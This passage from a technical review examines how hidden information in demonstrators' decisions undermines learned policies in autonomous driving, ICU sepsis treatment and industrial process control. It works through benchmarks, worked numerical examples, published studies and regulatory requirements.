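| Without a recurrent layer that read the target point late | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| With three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
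| With more data, radar and a wider camera view | 62 | 95.2 |

Only the third row adds information about the route; the second changes how the network uses the target point it already had. Before these changes, the student sometimes steered straight at a target in the next lane regardless of traffic, and its plans failed when the target lay behind it on a roundabout. The redesigned student did this less, but it also strayed from the route more often, because heading for the target had helped it recover from its errors.

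The final version still did badly on long routes through a town that Nguyen and colleagues had left out of its training data, scoring 3.5 compared with 36.3 for PDM-Lite. They attribute much of the remaining gap between student and teacher to ordinary weaknesses of cloning, such as compounding errors.

### Demonstrators who cannot be blindfolded

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with human demonstrators. Engineers can't hide a pedestrian from a human driver on a public road, or have the drivers in an existing dataset repeat their trips with less information. Adding the simulated data raised the student's score on one benchmark of real driving from 85.4 to 86.4. The benchmark tests don't settle the question, though, because Nguyen and colleagues used only the labels describing each simulated scene, not the teacher's driving.

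The mismatch is also different when the demonstrators are people. A human driver doesn't know another car's exact speed, and lidar may well measure its distance better, so the gap in uncertainty between driver and policy could shrink or even reverse. People can't see through a van either, although they can lean forward or hear a child shouting behind it. Their main advantage is probably outside knowledge and the ability to read other people, such as judging from a glance whether a pedestrian will wait.

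The closest equivalent to restricting a simulated teacher is to have people drive using only the learner's camera images, in a simulator or by remote control on a closed track. They would probably drive more cautiously than usual, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that a slightly conservative demonstrator with realistic sensing may teach a student better than a perfect driver who sees everything. Engineers would have to collect new data, however, and human drivers would take far longer to produce it than a program would.

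Engineers could instead filter existing recordings to remove moments when a driver responded to something the cameras missed, much as was done with the person-following robot's labels. In driving, this could make a policy drive less cautiously than it should. If the filter removes every case in which someone braked for a child behind a van, the remaining data will show drivers passing vans without slowing down. LEAD avoids this problem because its teacher drives more carefully around visible hazards, and a filter cannot add such behaviour to a recording.

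### Recording where the driver looks

Eye tracking can help train a policy as well as find missing inputs. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used it to discourage a cloned policy from relying on misleading details. They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of people driving in CARLA, along with where each person looked on the screen.

Their method turns the gaze points into a mask, which is a map of how much attention each part of the image received. With (x_i, y_i) for the gaze point in frame i, the mask before rescaling is

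g_i = Σ_j α^|j| · N( (x_i+j, y_i+j), γ² β^(−2|j|) )

where j runs from k frames earlier to k frames later. N is a bell-shaped spot of attention centred on the gaze point, and γ sets its width. Because α and β are below 1, spots from more distant frames are fainter and wider. Later frames help because people often look at an object just before it becomes important. Training then minimises

cloning loss + λ · average squared difference between the mask and the network's activity map

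The activity map shows which parts of the image most strongly activate the network, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The policy does not need gaze data when driving.

In CARLA, the method improved the driving score over plain behavior cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on new ones. The paper's headline figure of 76% compares this improvement with the next best method's improvement, not the driving scores themselves. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one model per method for this test, so chance could explain part of the difference.

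In the Atari experiments, gaze helped more when the screen displayed the player's previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' tests. Training with gaze raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27.1% with this display and 13.0% without it. But gaze did not fully correct for the misleading display. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the display scored lower than a plain clone without the display.

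Gaze can help a learner choose among recorded inputs but cannot supply a missing one. The mask covers only the recorded image, and participants were told to look only at the monitor. In a real car, a driver's glance outside the camera's view would still help an engineer list hidden inputs. If drivers often check a mirror just before changing lanes, the record should include what the mirror shows. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method does not address copycat failures.

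### Good scores on logs, failed turns on the road

Benchmarks based on driving logs have improved, but they can still miss basic failures. NAVSIM, one of the most widely used, is an open-loop test that gives a model a moment from a recorded drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds on safety, progress and comfort.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could turn at a junction. On NAVSIM's turns, the plans of four models succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases, even under a strict rule. The models then drove 269 turns in three simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which generate realistic images from recordings of real roads. Under a more relaxed rule, the same four models passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and simulator. Replays of the human drivers passed 88% to 100%.

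*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, compares overall scores. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ.

| Model | NAVSIM (from logs) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
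| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the closed-loop score is −0.60 for AlpaSim, 0.31 for HUGSIM and 0.09 for Odyssey. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only six models. The two models that score best in AlpaSim also skew its correlation, because their developers trained them in that simulator.

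Wang and colleagues judged NAVSIM more favourably than simple prediction error. Across eight methods, NAVSIM's safety-based score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive. Some methods still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, for example, was third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, apparently because it drove cautiously and was penalised for being too slow. NAVSIM's progress measure predicted the closed-loop score better than its collision measure did (0.83 against 0.45).

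The two results may differ because Wang and colleagues used published scores, which developers tend to report on benchmarks they have worked on. Five models in the turning tests had a simulator that their developers had worked on, and they passed an average of 64% of turns there, compared with 36% elsewhere. A high log score may therefore be informative about how a model drives in familiar surroundings, but much less so about how it will drive in a new simulator, and even less so about how it will drive on a new road.

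A gap between log scores and closed-loop driving is not enough to show that there is a hidden input. In the turning tests, failures usually began with a small error in the car's heading. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three models fail between 18% and 32% of turns that they otherwise passed. When the researchers corrected the heading error in each plan, 36 of 71 failed turns ended without incident. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, only three did. These results are consistent with compounding error, and the models improved without extra information about the scene.

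The remedy supports this reading. Lao Siji adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane but was not designed to turn at junctions. The researchers first gave it the route and the car's recent motion as inputs and trained it on human driving logs, which raised its success on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. DAgger-style training then raised it to 76%. The first gain may come partly from closing an intent asymmetry, although that step also included new training. The second step, however, added no inputs. Another cause of the gap lies outside the policy's inputs. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can stay close to the recorded path and still be hard for the car's controller to follow.

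Closed-loop averages can also hide failures. On HUGSIM, py123d_garage and WA-JEPA have almost the same overall score, but py123d_garage passed 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passed 68%. A quarter of HUGSIM's scenarios include a vehicle that steers towards the car being tested, so the overall score mostly measures reactions to scripted traffic. Replayed human drives, which cannot react, scored 0.88 without inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them.

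Simulators built from recordings are also limited when the hidden input is communication between people. In the AlpaSim tests, other road users repeat their recorded movements. A pedestrian who crossed after making eye contact with the original driver will cross at the same moment whatever the policy does, so the test can't show whether the pedestrian would have trusted a driverless car.

### What crash statistics can show about rare conditions

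Road records avoid the artificiality of simulators, and the largest come from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities. A study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have had. Waymo describes this as an 82% reduction in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

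These figures are good evidence that the cars crash less often than people under the mix of conditions in which they have driven. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that, in the institute's study, the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A combined figure would therefore change if the fleet drove more of its miles in one city, even if its driving in each city stayed the same.

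Rare conditions barely affect the average crash rate. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes, or 0.68 per million miles. If a certain kind of road closure accounted for one mile in 100,000, it would make up about 2,700 of Waymo's miles. Even if injury crashes were 100 times as frequent there as elsewhere, the expected number in those closures would be only about 0.2. To show with 95% confidence that the rate there was below the overall human rate of about 3.8 per million miles, the fleet would need to drive roughly 790,000 miles in such closures without an injury crash, which would take 79 billion miles of ordinary driving.

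In November 2026, regulators acted on a problem of this kind. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold vehicles back. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

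Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Crash statistics would therefore have missed these events. The department's finding is compatible with the low crash rates because the rates cover all driving, while the finding concerns a particular situation in which workers were exposed. None of these reports traces the incidents to a missing input or to the way Waymo trained its policy, so the incidents are not evidence of hidden confounding. They do show why an operator should count dangerous events that end harmlessly, and count them separately for each condition.

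### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, in force in 2026, includes approval tests for automated lane-keeping systems. Countries that apply it require that these systems not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In one track test, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. This tests how the system responds to a hazard that its sensors could not detect earlier. A demonstrator with more information than the system would be most misleading in this situation.

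The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to document their safety concept and undergo an audit of their safety management. Testing must cover relevant traffic scenarios on tracks and public roads, and simulation can contribute only if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. Manufacturers must also report safety-relevant events after approval. An engineer could use this framework to present the tests described in the previous section.

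California regulates driverless services through permits. The department imposed the November restriction by modifying Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but KQED doesn't report a specific test that Waymo must pass. Repeating the situation that caused the restriction, with varied signs, barriers and traffic, would be more informative than another few million miles of ordinary driving.

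The UN and EU rules set requirements for how a vehicle behaves and how its manufacturer manages safety. They do not require a comparison between what the demonstrators knew and what the policy can sense. A policy that learned from drivers who had information it lacks could therefore pass if that information made no difference in the scenarios tested.

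## Training and testing treatment policies

Clinicians act partly on information that hospital records leave out, such as how a patient looks, how frail they are, what the family wants, and the clinicians' own judgment of how ill the patient is. Namkoong and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely code what staff see or learn in conversation, and that emergency patients often have no earlier record. An undiagnosed heart condition, for example, can delay the recognition of sepsis (an extreme response to infection) and the first dose of antibiotics.

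Modellers can also leave out an input that hospitals record. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a diabetes model that represents each patient by a single blood-sugar measure, although guidelines recommend different treatments depending on kidney function. Adding kidney function would fix that model, but hospital records have no column for a doctor's impression that a patient is sicker than expected from the recorded measurements.

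### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, but their records don't include severity. Severely ill patients have a 60% survival rate with treatment and 40% without it. Mildly ill patients have a 95% survival rate with treatment and 90% without it. Clinicians can tell the two groups apart, and they treat 90% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones.

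Nine in ten treated patients are therefore severe cases. In the record, 63.5% of treated patients survive, compared with 85% of untreated patients, even though the treatment helps both severe and mild cases.

| Policy | Survival estimated from the record | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 63.5% | 77.5% |
| Treat no one | 85% | 65% |
| Clinicians | 74.25% | 74.25% |
| Clone, which treats half at random | 74.25% | 71.25% |

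An algorithm that learned from these outcomes would treat no one, which is the worst policy in the table, even though treating everyone would produce better results than the clinicians' decisions. The clone does less damage, but it still loses three percentage points because it can't direct treatment to severe patients, who benefit most.

This is strong confounding. Clinicians treat half of all patients, so the average odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so Γ, the limit on how far the odds can shift from the average, is 9. Namkoong and colleagues define Γ by comparing the two groups' odds directly, which makes it 81.

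### Early claims about sepsis

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The policy sorts patients into 750 states, chooses doses every four hours and aims to maximise survival at 90 days. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its choices had a higher value than the clinicians' and found that mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched its advice. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* claimed that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

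Nobody had given patients the alternative doses, so these claims rested on estimates from records. The finding about matching doses is also weak evidence. In the worked example, 15% of patients whose care matched "treat no one" died, compared with 36.5% of the others, so the same comparison would favor the worst policy. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which describes a learned policy for herbal prescriptions, acknowledges that agreement with a policy may only indicate that patients were better managed.

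In a critique by Jeter and colleagues, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the scoring method caused this result. The method, weighted importance sampling, is related to the weighted estimate described earlier for randomised data. It scores a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

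That argument rules out a simple preference for withholding drugs. But if the 750 states captured severity and there were enough data, the weighting would correct for it. The untreated patients' better health therefore suggests that either the states omit something important or too few severely ill patients went without drugs. Both problems can distort the score of any policy.

The reply also reports a check on the underlying model, which simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. A model of the worked example would also pass this check, because it would predict the clinicians' 74.25% survival exactly, but it would still rank the other policies wrongly.

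Komorowski and colleagues said that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. They also discussed a patient from the critique whose blood pressure stayed at 50 mmHg, below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while clinicians barely increased the vasopressors. They thought external factors were the most likely explanation, which would mean that the clinicians knew something that was not in the record.

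### Comfort care as a hidden input

One unobserved confounder is a decision to stop prolonging a patient's life and focus on comfort. Staff then withdraw vasopressors even as the patient deteriorates. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, warn that a policy trained on such records can learn to reduce support when it should increase it.

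Ren and Liao trained two policies on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. MedDT was trained to imitate clinicians' doses and took the patient's earlier doses as input. HCT-RL did not take earlier doses as input, and its training combined imitation with an estimate of each action's long-run value. They then changed every patient's lactate value, a blood measure that rises in shock, and kept the other measurements the same. Guidelines recommend more support as lactate rises.

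| Measure | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting clinicians' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value of the policy | 65.29 | 63.43 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises by about 10% |

MedDT scored better on both standard measures but gave the more dangerous response. Ren and Liao had no labels showing which patients were receiving comfort care, so they couldn't confirm that comfort care caused the drop. The two policies also differ in too many ways to tell which change helped. Hiding earlier doses from HCT-RL does not remove comfort-care decisions from the doses it learns to copy. A more direct remedy would be to record the goal of care and end each training episode when that goal changes.

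### How quickly conclusions dissolve

Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied the sensitivity model to sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III. They used the 72 hours after sepsis began, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and a reward of 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. To benchmark Γ, they measured how much the odds of treatment changed when they left out one recorded variable. The 90th percentile of this change was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48.

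As Bruns-Smith and Zhou raised Γ from 1 to 2.5, the recommended policy gave fewer patients fluids alone or little treatment, and more patients vasopressors. The clinicians had relied heavily on fluids, so this shift was not just a return to familiar choices. Bruns-Smith and Zhou present the study as a reason for caution, not as medical advice. The best treatment changed within a range of Γ that their benchmark makes plausible, so the record alone can't show which treatment is best.

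A benchmark can also give false reassurance. The next table applies their two values, and the true value of 9, to the worked example.

| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85% |
| 1.42 | 55.8% to 68.9% | 81.9% to 87.2% |
| 2.48 | 44.6% to 74.4% | 73.9% to 89.5% |
| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% |

An analyst who set Γ to 1.42 would conclude with apparent certainty that withholding treatment saves lives. The same would happen at any Γ below 2.43, the ratio of the two recorded death rates (36.5% and 15%). With the correct Γ, the analyst would avoid this wrong conclusion but still couldn't tell that treating everyone is better.

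Much weaker confounding can be just as misleading when it affects every decision, as in the earlier ten-decision example. The average stay in the AI Clinician's data has about 14 four-hour steps. Suppose that at each step clinicians treat severe patients 54% of the time and mild ones 46% of the time. About 90% of the patients treated at all 14 steps will be severe, the same share as among treated patients in the worked example. If survival rates also match that example, comparing patients treated throughout with patients never treated will be just as misleading.

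Robust methods reduce the damage from unobserved confounding but may not remove most of it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou simulated a small clinic with five decisions and a hidden variable that tended to persist from one decision to the next. Always giving a moderate treatment would have scored 0 on average. When policies could also use one earlier state as input, a method that ignored confounding scored −2.19 and the best robust policy scored −1.57.

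### A vasopressin rule with stronger evidence

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients at 227 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 versus 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute).

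After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The researchers also calculated an E-value, which is how strongly a hidden variable would have to be associated with both matching the rule and dying to explain the result away. With deaths this common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, RR. Inverting it so that it exceeds 1 gives 1.11, and

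E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)) ≈ 1.46

The same formula gives only about 1.27 for the end of the interval closest to no effect. In the worked example, severity multiplies the chance of treatment by 9 and the risk of death by at least 6. The vasopressin records didn't include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have associations stronger than 1.46.

Severity alone is an unlikely explanation, because doctors tend to give vasopressin to sicker patients, which would make the drug look worse. Comfort care is more plausible, because clinicians who have decided not to escalate treatment will not start vasopressin, and many of their patients will die. Since the rule recommends the drug for nearly everyone, those deaths would fall among patients whose treatment departed from the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest another possibility, that early vasopressin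 reflects closer monitoring.

The result also depended on modelling choices. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

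### Why a patient is not a test track

Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, whereas engineers can put a car through the same junction hundreds of times. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate (2023)* notes that the effect of a sepsis treatment on any one patient is largely unknowable, so even a death may not reveal a bad decision. As Steier notes, a clinical trial can't keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm learns.

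Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. In the sepsis simulator that Namkoong and colleagues used, a patient consists of a diabetes indicator, four vital signs and the current treatments, and dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal. A simulator learned from hospital records would be more detailed but would reproduce the confounding in those records. Developers therefore have to build up evidence in stages.

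| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with trial results | An analysis that gets a known treatment effect wrong | Errors about doses, timing or patients that the trial didn't cover |
| Negative controls | Hidden differences between patients that remain after adjustment | Hidden variables that don't affect the control |
| Silent running | Data faults, implausible doses, an unfamiliar mix of patients | What would happen if staff followed the advice |
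| Clinician-supervised use | Advice that conflicts with what staff see at the bedside | How the policy would do without supervision |
| Randomised trial | The average effect of using the policy, whatever is hidden | Rare harms, and effects in other settings |

**Comparison with trials.** In the worked example, a trial that assigned treatment at random would find 77.5% survival with treatment and 65% without, whereas the records show higher survival without treatment. With about 400 patients, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For vasopressin, The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test the learned rule's timing, so they don't refute the rule. Researchers could still check their method by applying it to a comparison that a trial did test. If the method found a benefit in the records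 that the trial didn't find, it would be suspect.

A good negative control outcome is affected by the hidden variable but not by the treatment. One example is a blood test taken before treatment and left out of the model. Any association between this outcome and treatment that remains after adjustment reveals confounding. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead tested whether following their rule predicted death in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks. It did not, but severity wouldn't affect that outcome either, so the test was unlikely to detect confounding by severity. Their other control, an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, is more informative. Following it was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which counts against the idea that early vasopressin is merely a sign of attentive care.

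MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes the developers' first study, XP1, which showed batches of patient data, with identities concealed, to off-duty intensive-care doctors. This kind of study can test the software's connection to current records and expose advice that looks unsafe given the recorded data. But reviewers who see only the data lack the same bedside information as the policy, so they would find it hard to notice what is missing.

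Clinicians supervising a policy can notice information missing from its inputs, so developers should ask them to give a reason whenever they reject its advice. A cluster of rejections for patients who "look worse than their numbers" would point to the missing input. Good results under supervision are weak evidence that the policy would perform well alone. Suppose the policy in the worked example recommends treating no one, and clinicians overrule it for every severe patient but follow it for every mild one. Survival would be 75%, slightly above the clinicians' usual 74.25%, but the policy alone would achieve only 65%.

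**Randomised trials.** Detecting a small improvement requires a large trial. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain from 74.25% to 77.5% survival, a trial comparing "treat everyone" with usual care would need about 5,400 patients. A trial of "treat no one" would need only about 770 to detect the harm, but if it ran to the end, about 35 more patients would die than under usual care. Investigators therefore need to run the cheaper checks first and set a rule for stopping the trial early.

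### Which policies have reached patients

Testing of the AI Clinician has moved from patient records to the bedside. Its second study, XP2, was designed to run the system in real time in four intensive-care units across two NHS trusts. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, including both doctors and patients, which is enough to study how doctors respond to the advice but far too few to measure an effect on survival. The study excludes patients who are "not for full active care", so staff screen out the comfort-care cases that could mislead the policy. A hospital that later used the system more widely would have to keep screening them out.

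Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their vasopressin rule prospectively, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Ventilator policies are at a similar stage. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, which its developers trained on data from more than 26,000 ventilated patients and evaluated only on past records.

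Researchers have tested learned policies on people outside intensive care. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite clinical results for a system that advises people with diabetes on insulin injections, and REINFORCE, a trial that used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication. Unlike a sepsis policy, a messaging system can safely learn by trying alternatives, because a badly chosen message does little harm.

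### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, software that recommends treatment for individual patients generally counts as a medical device under Regulation 2017/745. The manufacturer must support its claims with a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after release. The EU AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must identify relevant gaps in their training data and design for human oversight.

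US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. The software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, and must let users review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. If the software counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration can often clear it as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so a manufacturer doesn't always need a randomised trial.

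The EU's requirement on data gaps gives developers a reason to list information that clinicians had but the record lacks. The US condition on independent review protects patients only if clinicians can also tell what information the software lacks. A screen that lists the recorded inputs behind a recommendation should therefore also show that the software has no data on the patient's appearance or goals of care.

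## Training and testing industrial controllers

Plant operators act on a lot of information that is missing from the data historian, the database that stores a plant's sensor readings and control settings. They hear a pump labouring, smell a leak, notice that the feedstock is wetter than usual, prepare for a planned shutdown, or take a call from the unit that receives their product. Some of this information is recorded elsewhere, such as in laboratory results, maintenance schedules and shift logs, so an engineer can often add it to the training data. Sounds and smells usually aren't recorded unless someone installs a microphone or a gas sensor.

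Industrial logs also contain little evidence of what a good operator was responding to, because the operator cancels disturbances before they show up in the output.

### A log with the wrong sign

Let y be how far a plant's output is from its target, x a control setting and d a slowly varying disturbance, such as moisture in the feedstock:

y_t+1 = 2x_t + d_t

The operator senses d and sets x_t = −0.4d_t, which cancels four-fifths of it:

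y_t+1 = 2(−0.4d_t) + d_t = 0.2d_t

The historian stores x and y but not d. Because d = −2.5x throughout the log, the recorded output, 2x + d, equals −0.5x. Regressing y on x therefore fits the log exactly, with a slope of −0.5, although the true effect of x on y is +2. When d is 10, the operator sets x to −4 and the output is 2. An optimiser that used the fitted model to bring the output to 0 would set x to 0, and the output would rise to 10.

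Cloning fails differently. While d holds still, y = 0.2d, so d = 5y and the operator's setting is −0.4 × 5y = −2y. A clone that learns x = −2y fits the log exactly. When the clone runs the plant, however, its setting depends on the output:

y_t+1 = 2(−2y_t) + d = −4y_t + d

This rule has the same resting point as the operator's, y = 0.2d, but it multiplies any deviation from that point by −4 at each step. With d = 10 and an initial error of 0.01:

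| Step | Output y | Clone's setting x | Deviation from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | −4.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.96 | −3.92 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 2.16 | −4.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.36 | −2.72 | −0.64 |
| 4 | 4.56 | −9.12 | 2.56 |
| 5 | −8.24 | 16.48 | −10.24 |

The operator never had this problem, because the operator responded to d and not to y.

A simulator fitted to the same log would not show the instability. It would predict y_t+1 = −0.5 × (−2y_t) = y_t, so an error of 0.01 would stay at 0.01. This matters because developers often use simulators for safety. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), for example, explains that a policy learned online could overheat the servers.

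Engineers can force a cloned controller to be stable. In one set of tests in *Dissipative Imitation Learning for Discrete Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2023), at most 5% of controllers trained by plain gradient descent remained stable, compared with 100% of those trained under a stability constraint. But a stable clone still lacks the input that the operator used. In the plant above, a rule x = −ky with k positive is stable only if k is below 0.5. Any such rule leaves the output above 5 when d is 10, whereas the operator achieves 2.

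Giving the clone its previous setting as an input creates a new ambiguity. While the disturbance d is constant, at least three rules fit the log equally well: x_t = −2y_t, x_t = x_{t−1}, and x_t = 0.8x_{t−1} − 0.4y_t. The first is unstable, and the second never responds to a change in d. The third works because it equals −0.4(y_t − 2x_{t−1}), and the expression in brackets is d one step earlier. An engineer can identify the third rule only by knowing that the true effect of x is +2.

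### How control engineers deal with feedback

Estimating such effects while a controller is running is called closed-loop system identification. Engineers often have to do this because switching the controller off may be unsafe or too expensive. According to *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024), the central difficulty is that feedback creates a correlation between inputs and outputs through unmeasurable disturbances. In imitation learning terms, these disturbances are unobserved confounders.

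The direct approach fits outputs to inputs as if there were no feedback. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, analysed the resulting bias and showed how a suitable noise model can avoid it. That remedy would not help in the plant above, because the wrong slope predicts every output perfectly and leaves no noise to model.

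**Injected test signals.** Suppose an engineer adds small, random, recorded nudges c to the operator's settings, so that x = −0.4d + c and y = 0.2d + 2c. The nudges are unrelated to d and affect y only through x, so they make a valid instrument:

E[c·y] / E[c·x] = 2

Ordinary regression on the same data can still be badly wrong. If the nudges are half as large as the operator's own adjustments, it gives a slope of exactly 0, as if the control did nothing. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) also divides the input into unknown feedback and a known signal. It allows earlier nudges to influence later feedback, as they would if an operator noticed their effects and compensated.

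**Recorded set-point changes.** A set-point is a controller's target value. If the operator follows x = 0.5r − 0.4d, where r is a recorded change in the target, then y = r + 0.2d. Regressing y on r gives 1, regressing x on r gives 0.5, and dividing 1 by 0.5 gives 2. *On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (2020) applies the same division at each frequency and finds a significant bias when it uses the direct approach instead. The changes in r must be unrelated to d. Changes set by a production schedule would meet this condition, but the estimate would be biased if an operator lowered the target because the feedstock smelled wrong.

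**Joint modelling.** The two regressions on r form a simple joint model, with one describing the operator and the other describing the plant and operator together. *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* (2023) uses a related method that estimates only the combined behaviour, then works out the plant's part from the controller's known formula. That suits a programmed controller, but a human operator has no known formula, so an engineer has to estimate the operator's response as well. For nonlinear plants, which are harder to model, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that fitting from the outside signal reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

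Knowing the true effect also helps with imitation. An engineer who knows that the effect is 2 can calculate the hidden input, d_t = y_{t+1} − 2x_t, for every step in the old log, then clone the operator's response to it. This works provided that nothing else disturbs the output.

### Policies learned from plant records

The most direct evidence that logs are a poor substitute for experiments comes from a Google data centre. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues trained three models to control the fans and water valves that cool a large server floor, then let each control the cooling for about a day.

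| Training data | Cost of power and water |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes within safe limits | 110.2 |
| A week of logs from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of a controller choosing whatever looked best | 140.4 |

The logs contained 56 times as much data as the random test. Lazic and colleagues suggest that the second model learned the old controllers' rule instead of the effects of the fans and valves. That rule kept the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset from that of the incoming water. The third result shows that new data are not enough without deliberate variation.

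The comparison covers only periods when temperatures and pressures were close to target. Without that restriction, the first two costs were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6), although the log-trained model kept conditions further from target. The old controllers were automatic and acted on sensor readings, so the experiment shows the effect of feedback and narrow data, not of anything a person sensed.

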